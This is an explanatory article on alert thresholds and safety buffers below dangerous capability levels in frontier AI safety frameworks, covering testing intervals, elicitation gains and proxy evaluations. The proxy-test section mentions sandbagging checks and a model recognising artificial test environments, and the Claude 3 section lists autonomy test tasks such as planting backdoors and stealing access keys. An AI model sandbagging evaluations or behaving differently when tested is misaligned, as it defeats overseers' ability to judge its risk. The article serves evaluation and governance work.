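# Alert thresholds and safety buffers below dangerous AI capability levels

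## What an alert level is and why it sits below the critical level

An alert level is a capability level that an AI developer sets as a warning, below the level it considers dangerous. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. When a model reaches the alert level, the developer has to test it more thoroughly, prepare protections, or in some versions stop training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has called its alert levels yellow lines, and Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, calls them alert thresholds.

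Developers write these levels into frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

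The frameworks are unusual rules because they deal mostly with hazards that nobody had observed when the rules were written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, describes risks that are absent at the time of writing but could emerge rapidly. Companies first adopted the frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still described as a "voluntary framework". California has since made part of this compulsory. Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes capability thresholds and to comply with it. The bill allows for several tiers of threshold, but leaves developers to decide where to set them and whether to have a lower one at all.

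### The critical level and the cost of crossing it

The critical level is the capability at which, under a company's framework, a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL). According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets a CCL by tracing the main paths through which a model could lead to severe harm and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need. One CCL is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that researches better AI, at roughly comparable cost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one of Anthropic's critical levels, which is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI has two levels,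 High and Critical, and uses "Critical" only for the higher one, but both fit the definition here because it requires safeguards before release at High.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a critical level as a threshold that defines when a risky activity may go ahead. The activity may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, and it may still go ahead above the threshold if the developer has put adequate safety measures in place.

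Security accounts for much of that burden. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that around 8% of its employees were working on security-adjacent matters as it prepared for ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its package of protections for the first critical level. It expected the new security standard to change every aspect of employees' daily workflows. Google stops short of recommending the higher security levels for its cyber CCL, partly because it judges the "costs to innovation" likely unwarranted.

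Before release, the developer also has to build classifiers, smaller models that watch for misuse, and let outside experts attack the finished system. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, expected these attacks to take at least many dozens of hours per topic and would release the model only if the experts failed. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, conceded that Google DeepMind's measures might slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. Delay may be the largest burden. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

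All of these requirements take effect at a single point on the scale, the critical level. A developer must meet all of them if its model is just over that level, but may have to do very little if the model is just under it.

### Three reasons to act earlier

Developers need an alert level below the critical level for three reasons: they don't test continuously, their tests aren't fully accurate, and their safeguards take time to put in place.

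Serious evaluations are slow, partly because they often involve fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrow task), so developers test at intervals. Capability grows between tests, and a model can be below the critical level at one test and beyond it at the next. Anthropic called this overshooting. It designed its tests to trigger at slightly lower capabilities than the ones it worried about. Its testing interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and it aimed for a larger, sixfold buffer. Google's alert thresholds likewise account for the chance that a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) before the next assessment.

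Tests also understate capability. Their results depend on elicitation, which is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. METR warns that without a dedicated effort an evaluation may significantly underestimate a model. One cause is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal looks like inability until somebody finds a prompt that gets past it. OpenAI's framework, in METR's excerpts, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. People trying to misuse a model may have more time and better tools than the testers had.

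*Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. Staff informally estimated the chance that the model would pass the yellow lines after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put it at 30% for autonomous replication, 30% for at least one of the CBRN yellow lines, and 5% for cyber. A commenter writing as Anthropic staff cautioned against reading much confidence into the 30%, since the estimate included uncertainty about which yellow lines the company would use in the next round. A buffer protects against capability that the tests missed only if that capability is smaller than the buffer, and nobody can measure it directly.

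Lastly, safeguards take time to build, so the work has to start before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that it was already preparing its ASL-3 measures, and it activated them about twenty months later, in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. That overstates the minimum lead time, perhaps by a lot, because the company might have worked faster if an earlier model had required the measures. But Anthropic said it started early because it wanted to be ready before the protections might be required and expected to need several rounds of refinement, which suggests that the work is hard to speed up.

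The developer can allow for fast capability growth and weak tests by setting the alert level below the critical level and testing again when a model reaches it. Safeguards take time to build, so work on them has to start when a model reaches the alert level. An alert level that leads only to more testing addresses the first two problems but leaves the developer without the safeguards.

### Warnings and lower tiers

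The main variants differ in what they flag.

| Name | Developer | What it flags | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Anthropic | A capability too risky to store or deploy under current protections | Critical level |
| Yellow line | Anthropic | Tests no longer rule out the red line | Alert level: a warning |
| Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Google DeepMind | Heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation | Critical level |
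| Alert threshold | Google DeepMind | A model may reach a CCL before the next assessment | Alert level: a warning |
| Tracked Capability Level (TCL), added April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Alert level: a lower tier |

A model passes a yellow-line or red-line test by showing the dangerous skill. The Anthropic commenter in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* explained that yellow-line tests are easier to build or run than red-line tests, and that any model that fails the easier test would also fail the harder one. One example tested whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. The full task included registering a misspelt version of a web domain, a step Anthropic dropped because there are only so many good misspellings of its own domain. If a model fails the shortened task, the red line is ruled out, assuming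 decent elicitation. A model that passes might or might not be dangerous. In the commenter's account, Anthropic had this margin in task difficulty as well as a margin in the scale of training, the sixfold compute buffer.

An alert threshold is defined more loosely than a critical capability level (CCL). Google sets it "marginally earlier" than the CCL and may base it on test results, expert judgement or other information. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer examines the model more closely and decides what to do next in a response plan.

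Yellow lines and alert thresholds only warn that a model may be nearing the critical level. Neither developer claims that harm begins at these lines. If a closer look shows that the model is still far from the critical level, the alarm was false and the developer can reasonably set it aside. A TCL is different because Google associates it with a harm of its own. The CBRN version covers help to poorly or moderately resourced actors that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. A model at that level needs its own risk assessment and, where the risk calls for it, its own mitigations, however far it is from the CCL.

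The other TCL is a less clear example of an alert level. It concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out the details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight, but the CCLs above it concern AI research. A developer whose model reaches this TCL could learn little about how close the model is to automating a research team.

Usage outside the two companies blurs the distinction further. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a proposed roadmap for trustworthy AI, uses the term "yellow line" for an early-warning indicator but also calls for stricter safety protocols for every model beyond it, which makes the line both a warning and a tier. A lower threshold is also not always an alert level. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities it labels CB-1, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which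 relate to novel ones. It applied ASL-3 protections to the model. CB-1 marks a serious danger in its own right, so it is a critical level even though CB-2 sits above it.

### Gaming

When crossing a threshold burdens a developer, the developer has a reason to find its model below it. Gaming means changing the test, the effort put into it, its timing, the reading of its results or the definition of the threshold so that a model is recorded below the threshold. This need not involve lying, since a team under deadline can make a series of defensible choices that all favor that outcome. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in 2024 when it argued for deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. It wrote that doing so helps to prevent "production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", though it makes the thresholds somewhat crude or arbitrary.

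Weak elicitation is probably the easiest form to fall into, because a developer only has to stop early. Anthropic pointed out that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous skill and training the model to have it. If that is right, elicitation has no natural end point, and a developer can defend almost any amount of it as reasonable.

The choice of test matters most when the critical level is described in plain English, as it usually is. "Significantly help" could be tested with a multiple-choice quiz or a laboratory trial with novices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic only 25% on how quantitative its thresholds were. The company didn't indicate how it would measure even the most precise threshold, on AI research. A critic in *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy*, a discussion of the October 2024 version, complained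 that the policy no longer contained predefined evaluations and that employees now designed and ran them. Some of that flexibility is surely needed because tests quickly become outdated, but the people who choose the tests work for the company that bears the consequences if a model passes.

A company can also stay below a threshold by delaying the assessment. After a model's first release, Google repeats the full assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Google has to make that judgement before running the thorough tests, so deciding that a version doesn't yet meet these conditions postpones the result.

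Ambiguous test results leave room for a developer to interpret them in its own favour. Under its 2023 policy, if a test triggered before the next protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse whether the model was really close to danger or the test had been overly conservative. That analysis is reasonable, but a developer that hopes to resume training has a reason to prefer the second answer, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether that preference influenced it.

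The last form is redefining the threshold, and here too an innocent change looks much like a self-serving one. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either aggregate AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. A company could double its researchers' output without doubling the pace of capabilities progress, so the threshold depended on the reading. Anthropic said the new wording did not significantly change the policy's substance. Fixing an ambiguity is good practice, but it also shows that the developer who writes a threshold can change it.

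An alert level adds a second, lower line, which might reduce these five forms of gaming or attract them. It might reduce them because developers have little reason to dodge a warning that causes little disruption, and because a small fudge at the lower line can still leave some of the buffer in place. But some alerts are disruptive enough to give developers a reason to stay under the lower line too. According to the commenter in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, when a model passed a test for the lower, "yellow" line, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either stronger protections or new tests showing the model to be below the red line. The commenter said a pause involves moving people around, interrupting other projects and a good deal of other disruption.

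## How wide the safety buffer has to be

The buffer has to be wide enough that a model won't cross it between two tests, or while engineers are still building the safeguards. But if it is too wide, the alarm goes off for models that are nowhere near dangerous, and staff learn to discount it. Anthropic and Google both gave numbers for their buffers in their first frameworks, which makes it possible to check whether they were wide enough.

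### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

Anthropic measured both its 4x testing interval and its 6x buffer in effective compute. If a company trains a new model with three times the compute of the old one and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute grows 6x. The testing interval applied even during a training run, and Anthropic made the buffer wider than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests.

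The worst case is a model that tests just below the alert level. If the alert level is 1 unit of effective compute, the critical level is 6. A model tested at 0.99 triggers no alert, so the company keeps training until the next test, at almost 4. That test triggers the alert, but the model is now only a factor of 6/4, or about 1.5, below the critical level. That remaining factor has to cover growth while the tests run, skills that the tests missed, and growth while the company builds safeguards.

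Most models would have more room than this. If the alert level is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 4x stretch between two tests (on a logarithmic scale), the typical overshoot is 2x, which leaves 3x. But a safety margin has to hold in the bad cases too, and it would not be unusual for a model to test just below the alert level.

The 6x was also more of an aim than a measurement. In the tests for autonomy, a model reached the alert level if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as a pass on a task. Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% mark to implement the buffer, but it didn't explain why half the tasks should correspond to a sixfold gap in compute. It also didn't treat 6x as a minimum, since it would replace a test as overly conservative if the buffer turned out to be wider than that.

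### A rule for the minimum width

The same arithmetic gives a general rule:

buffer ≥ G × E × S

G is the largest increase in effective compute that can happen after one test and before the company has the results of the next. In Anthropic's design, G was 4, plus any growth while the tests ran.

E is the gain from eliciting more capability from the same model after the test, expressed as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect. Some of the gain comes from techniques that the testers knew about but didn't apply, and some from techniques that nobody had invented yet. If the testers elicited everything that anyone ever will, E is 1.

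S is the growth factor from when the alarm goes off until the safeguards are built and working. If the company stops training when the alarm goes off, S is 1.

The factors multiply because each acts on a model that the others have already enlarged. Suppose a model grows 4x between tests and its users then find a technique worth another 5x. It performs like a model 20x larger than the one that passed. With a 6x buffer, that is more than three times the critical level. To be safe against a 5x gain, Anthropic would have needed a 20x buffer, even if it paused training as soon as the alarm went off. With a 6x buffer and a 4x interval, the product of E and S can't exceed 1.5.

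A developer can make G smaller by testing more often. OpenAI's first framework promised a test at every 2x increase, which would leave 3x of a 6x buffer, compared with 1.5x at 4x intervals. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might also need 2x intervals, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in elicitation. Moving from 4x to 2x intervals would raise the number of tests from three to six in a run that multiplies effective compute by 100. But even continuous testing would only bring G down to 1. A developer facing a later 5x gain from better elicitation would still need a 5x buffer, because testing more often with the same techniques doesn't reveal what better ones would bring out.

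### How much later elicitation can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic estimate of such gains. It surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. Because each technique had its own benchmark, the paper converts the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the ratio C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that uses the technique, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to match its performance.

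The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Most are based on cases in which a small model with a given technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on how much training compute the technique is worth. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

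Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5x the training computation would, and some as much as using more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but running the improved model could be expensive. An agent built on GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming benchmark, a gain equivalent to more than 10x the training computation, but it used about 80 times the computation per problem. That expense matters less for safety than for business, because somebody who wants a dangerous answer once can pay for a hundred attempts.

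These figures can't be used directly as values of E, because only methods that testers overlook, or that appear later, add to E. A competent tester already gives the model tools and lets it reason step by step, so the test result includes those gains. Anthropic also included some of them in its 2023 definition of the critical level, which counted a model as dangerous if it had the relevant skill immediately or could acquire it through further techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training, using the best methods known at the time.

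A few techniques in the survey improved on models that already had others. These cases are closer to the situation after a capability test, when the testers have used the good methods of the day and somebody then finds a better one. One group of researchers had trained a second model, a verifier, to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems. Another group trained the verifier on every step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer, which Davidson and colleagues estimate was an improvement of about 8x over the earlier verifier. They put a set of refinements to AlphaCode, a programming system that was already elaborate, at about 6x. On this evidence an E of 5 is a reasonable planning figure, though it rests on a few cases from 2022 and 2023, in mathematics and programming.

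This estimate may be too high, because published techniques are the ones that worked, and researchers tend to report them on the benchmarks where they worked best. Developers have also since built step-by-step reasoning into their models, so some of the easy gains are no longer available. The estimate could also be too low, because people combine techniques, and a test with a fixed deadline will rarely include all of them. Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in any single estimate and trusted the figures only in aggregate. They concluded that a safety buffer could be prudent, with protective measures starting at capabilities below those known to be hazardous.

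Anthropic's testers have also left out known methods. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that, in the company's first year under the policy, some evaluations lacked standard techniques that might have brought out slightly better performance. It names chain-of-thought (the step-by-step prompting above) and best-of-N, which means taking the best of several answers. Anthropic expected the difference to be small and found its models far enough from the thresholds anyway. Davidson and colleagues had estimated the gain from chain-of-thought at more than 9x on many benchmarks, but the gain varies so much between tasks that Anthropic may well have been right. Still, the omission shows that E can exceed 1 without any new invention, even at a company that was trying to elicit well.

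The width of the buffer also depends on how long the model stays exposed to later techniques. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again in a few months and add protections, so the buffer has to cover only the gains that arrive before then. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can't add protections to those copies, and E keeps growing for as long as anybody uses the model.

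### From compute to months

A developer needs a growth rate to convert a buffer measured in compute into the time engineers will have to finish the safeguards. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied annual growth of 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from more efficient algorithms, and 3x from improvements after training. The 3x figure was an informal estimate.

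At 35x a year, models cross a 6x buffer in about six months. They cover the 4x between tests in a little under five months, and the remaining 1.5x lasts about six weeks. Testing uses up much of that time, since Anthropic wanted to complete its tests and the resulting decision within about a month, during which models grow 1.3x. In the worst case, a company that kept training during the tests would get its alarm with almost none of the buffer left.

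The same estimate can be used to calculate S. The rule already has a separate factor for elicitation, so S has to exclude the 3x for improvements after training, which leaves about 12x a year. If a company kept training for six months while it built safeguards, S would be about 3.4. With G at 4 and E at 5, the buffer would have to be close to 70x. If it kept training for the twenty months that Anthropic spent on its ASL-3 protections, S would be about 60 and the buffer would have to be more than 1,200x.

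No developer would set an alert level that far down, since the alarm would go off for models about two years behind the dangerous one. So a company with a buffer of 6x, or even 20x, is relying on either stopping training when the alarm goes off or starting on the safeguards before any alarm. Anthropic promised to stop training, but in practice it started on the safeguards early.

Effective compute is an abstract unit. For some skills, a more direct measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2024, Anthropic defined an early checkpoint on the way to automated AI research as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Suppose a developer sets its alert level at 2-hour tasks and its critical level at 16-hour tasks. A model's task length would have to double three times to get from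 one to the other.

METR tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) calculates three doubling times from the same data, each using a different starting point for the series. The last column below subtracts six months to account for a model that scores just under the alert level and isn't tested again for half a year.

| Models counted | Doubling time | Time from 2-hour to 16-hour tasks | Time left if the alarm comes six months late |
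|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | about 19 months | about 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 13 months | about 7 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | under 9 months | under 3 months |

The buffer is three doublings in every row. If the alarm comes late, a developer still has over a year to build safeguards at the older rate, but less than three months at the recent rate. A better elicitation technique, discovered late, could also use up that time. If it doubles the length of task a model can manage, it removes one of the three doublings, which is three months at the fastest rate.

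METR's figures are quite uncertain. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the critical level in this example is at the limit of what it can measure. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At the 89-day rate, a 20% error equals about a month of progress, which is a good part of the time left in the last row. The example is also already out of date, because METR has measured Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, which means it has reached both levels.

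### Testing intervals and how they changed

The testing interval is the part of the rule that developers control most directly, and both companies have loosened theirs.

| Framework | Test after this much growth | Test after this much time | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | 6x |
| Google, 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
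| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements | No number |
| Google, February 2025 | No number ("regularly") | No number | Enough to last until the next test |

Google estimated in 2024 that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It wanted to be confident that a model would trigger its warning tests before coming within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level (CCL). But it also aimed to test after every 6x increase, so a model just under the alert level at one test could be at the CCL by the next. Growth between tests alone would use up the whole buffer, leaving no room for elicitation or safeguards, unless the tests triggered well before the 6x mark. Google's wording allows for that, since "before" sets a minimum, but it didn't say how much earlier it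 expected the tests to trigger.

The 2025 version has no figures for either. Instead, it ties the alert threshold to the next round of tests ("before the evaluations are run again"), so the buffer depends on the schedule. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small, which is sensible when growth rates change as much as they have. It also plans to test any model that might be an exceptional jump over earlier ones. But outsiders can't check the buffer, because without a published interval they don't know how much growth it has to cover. The definition also doesn't account for S. If the buffer lasts exactly until the next test, there is no time to build anything after that test.

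In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the 4x trigger, dropped the 6x figure, and extended the calendar trigger from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Anthropic accepted more growth between tests in exchange for better elicitation, and its own numbers can be used to estimate how much more. The 4x trigger in the 2024 policy covers gains from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. The calendar trigger covers later improvements, which Anthropic had no good way to measure and informally put at 3x a year. At that rate, they come to about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Combined with a 4x increase in compute, the worst case is 5.3x under the old schedule, just inside a 6x buffer, and 6.9x under the new one, which exceeds the buffer.

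That is an increase of about a third. If the extra time lets testers find even one technique they would otherwise have missed, and techniques improve capabilities by anything close to what Davidson and colleagues estimated, the longer interval is the better choice. Anthropic's argument is therefore good, provided that the teams use the time for more thorough testing. The policy called for tests that match what a realistic attacker could do, on models without safety training. It also let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, shorten the 4x interval for a model just below a threshold. A shorter interval there would recover some of the lost margin, but the policy did not require it.

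Critics objected mainly to Anthropic's loose wording of the schedule. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the new policy, one commenter argued that it no longer committed Anthropic to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The company promised to test models "routinely" to see whether they needed a full assessment, but didn't say how often, so the full assessment might not begin within six months. The commenter agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, and was mostly annoyed that vague wording makes it hard to compare companies' commitments. The old schedule was also unclear to a commenter in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, who couldn't tell whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards.

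Anthropic also missed its own deadline once, disclosing in 2024 that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to refine them. At growth of 35x a year, three days adds about 3%, so the delay hardly mattered. Anthropic concluded from this and similar lapses that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of its own compliance. The need for flexibility is more debatable, because a fixed date is one of the few parts of a testing regime that an outsider can verify.

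Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internal models if Anthropic judges that they could add significant risk. At the 89-day doubling time, task lengths would quadruple between two reports published six months apart.

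### Where the method breaks down

All of this assumes that effective compute tracks the skills that matter, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Companies also measure it differently, so a 6x increase at one may not equal a 6x increase at another. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking a model's average error in predicting text. A year later it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the matter "an open research question" and said it might switch to another metric. Google used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past models, to combine model size, data, algorithms and compute in one number.

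The relationship between compute and a particular skill is looser still. Davidson and colleagues examined Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers and that chose its answers by majority vote. They estimated the gain from these two techniques at 6x on one set of grade-school mathematics problems. On a harder set the estimate was 1,200,000x, which they attributed to a failure of their formula rather than a real effect. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions and none on many other language tests. A developer that allows 5x for elicitation has picked a number from a very wide range, and nobody has established where the gain for helping a novice build a weapon falls in that range.

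Some improvements have no compute equivalent. Davidson and colleagues describe researchers who connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, after which the system could look up a procedure, write the control code and synthesise several substances. More training compute would not have given the model access to that equipment. If a dangerous skill depends on such a connection, a model can go from harmless to harmful with no change in effective compute, and a testing schedule based on compute would not trigger a new test.

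Progress can also come in jumps. Suppose an attack requires ten consecutive steps to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A developer tracking performance on each step would see a modest improvement and nothing alarming, even though the attack had gone from unlikely to probable. Elicitation has a similar effect, because many techniques help little until a model reaches a certain size. G and E then rise together, and multiplying an average growth rate by an average gain underestimates the buffer.

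Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to run the next test. It is a much weaker measure of how far a model is from a particular dangerous skill, and setting the buffer at a larger multiple of compute doesn't fix that. To measure that distance, developers have to test the skill itself or something close to it.

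## How early-warning tests judge that a model is close

Developers can rarely test a dangerous skill directly. They won't ask a novice to make a real pathogen with a model's help, and they can't hand a research team's work to a model for months as a test. So an early-warning evaluation uses a proxy, which is an easier, narrower or safer task that a dangerous model should still be able to do.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

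As with yellow-line tests, failing nearly rules out the dangerous skill, but passing doesn't establish that the model has it. Suppose, for illustration, that testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has reached the critical level. A model at that level would pass the proxy test 95% of the time, and a model below it would pass 40% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is at the critical level drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 21%, so it is still probably below that level. Testers can reasonably stop after a failure, but they need a harder test after a pass.

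A proxy test also becomes less informative as models improve. If 90% of harmless models pass it, a pass raises the 10% probability to only 10.5%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice biology questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm. A model that can't answer questions about cloning DNA is unlikely to guide a novice through the procedure. Even one that answers them well might leave out a crucial step, and the novice might lack the manual skill to follow its instructions.

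Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind then asked it open-ended questions, and its answers were mostly accurate but added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly equipped attacker would need. Experts also worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, comparing the model's help with what they could find online, and found that the model mostly saved time. The company concluded from all of this that the model was below the critical level, which the first two tests alone could not have shown.

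Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for a similar sequence, in which the company might start with a simple quiz and run the thorough tests only if the model did well. This saves a lot of work, but the sequence misses a dangerous model if any stage misses it. If each of two stages independently catches 95% of dangerous models, together they catch only about 90%.

Google DeepMind tests AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It leaves out two tasks that need internet access and scores the model on the rest against solutions written by humans. The company treats the benchmark as a leading indicator because it expects scores to rise before a model can speed up AI research. Real research involves much more than these tasks, so a model that still does badly on them is unlikely to speed it up much. In November 2025,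 Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the tasks, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold.

This is good evidence that the model couldn't automate a whole research team, since such a team has to do work like the RE-Bench tasks. It is weaker evidence about Google's other critical level for AI research, a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A model could speed up research without being able to complete any of these tasks alone, for example by writing routine code for thousands of engineers.

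A failure is also only informative if the test worked and the model performed as well as it could. Google DeepMind checked samples of its test records for twelve kinds of fault, including hallucinations and broken tools. It also checked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to avoid being flagged as dangerous. It found none, but in some records Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. This somewhat weakens the evidence from a failure, because a model that can recognise tests could sandbag only on them.

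### Claude 3 and the first yellow lines

Anthropic first applied its yellow lines to Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, Anthropic ran several rounds of tests on a version of the model that refused fewer requests, improving its elicitation each round.

| Area | What would trigger the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Passing at least half of five tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass | Failed at least three of the five |
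| Biology, with human users | Non-experts gain more than 25% in accuracy on bioweapon-relevant questions, compared with using Google alone | A minor gain |
| Biology, model alone | A 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets | Below the trigger on both |
| Cyber | Success in at least one of five tries, in at least two of six classes of expert task, and experts judge that the model shows a security researcher's intuition | 30% on one task, with substantial hints |

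The autonomy tasks were to add a secret backdoor to a widely used web framework, train a backdoor into an open-source language model, steal users' access keys through a database flaw, set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web domain, and write a simple self-spreading program. Anthropic sometimes started with an easier version of a task, and Claude 3 Opus passed one of these, the fake-service task without the misspelt domain. On the language-model task, it got an open-source model running and fine-tuned a smaller one on data it had made, but it couldn't debug training across several graphics processors and never produced the backdoor. Most of its failures came from giving up, hallucinating or making simple mistakes.

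Every tester has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert, and these older tests set different rules. In biology, any one result over its threshold was enough, while in cyber the model had to reach the required scores and experts also had to find its work impressive. Suppose a developer runs three independent tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If one positive result is enough for an alert, the developer misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models. If all three must be positive, it misses almost half. However, requiring only one positive result also causes more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 14% of harmless models would trigger an alert.

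Real tests aren't independent, though, because weak elicitation lowers all the scores together. For example, Claude 3 Opus did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests and on two general science quizzes, despite being a stronger model. Anthropic suspected that it hadn't brought out everything the model could do, and said it had built extra margin into its thresholds for this reason.

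The 25% trigger works as long as Claude 2.1 remains the baseline. If a developer instead compared each new model with its predecessor, three successive gains of 20% would raise scores by 73% without setting off an alert.

The autonomy mark also caused a dispute, because Anthropic's 2023 policy used it as both the critical level and an alert level. The policy defined a model that needs ASL-3 protections as one that succeeds on 50% of the autonomy tasks, but its appendix used the same 50% mark to implement the safety buffer. In May 2024 Anthropic introduced the terms "red line" and "yellow line", and its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus called the 50% mark a yellow line.

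The opening post of the discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of presenting its ASL-3 threshold as a mere yellow line. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology differed. Another commenter reconciled most of the text by reading the red line as a 50% success rate across all tasks of this type and difficulty, and the five tasks as a sample of them. The critic accepted that the policy had been ambiguous and withdrew the accusation. Claude 3 Opus scored below the mark, so Anthropic never had to decide what passing it would mean.

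But the commenter who proposed this reading also argued that passing half of the five tasks would be a poor warning if they were a fair sample of the red-line tasks. A model could easily be at the red line and still do badly on such a small sample.

### Where to put the pass mark

Test scores are noisy. A model that would average 60% over many versions of a test might score 54% on one version and 66% on another. The usual measure of this spread is the standard error. If a model at the critical level would average a certain score, the alert level has to sit below that score by a margin that depends on the standard error:

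alert level = critical level − z × standard error

The factor z depends on how sure the developer wants to be of catching a model at the critical level. For 95% confidence, z is about 1.64, the one-sided value, because only scores that are too low cause a missed warning. With a standard error of 5 points, the margin is about 8 points, so if the critical level corresponds to a score of 60%, the alert level should be about 52%. This margin covers noise in the test and is added to the compute-based buffer, which covers growth between tests.

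A wider margin reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms. The table below uses the same test, with a critical level of 60% and a standard error of 5 points, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The last column is for a model whose true average is 50%, well below the critical level.

| Alert level | Chance of missing a model at the critical level | Chance of an alert for a model 10 points below it |
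|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 2% |
| 55% | 16% | 16% |
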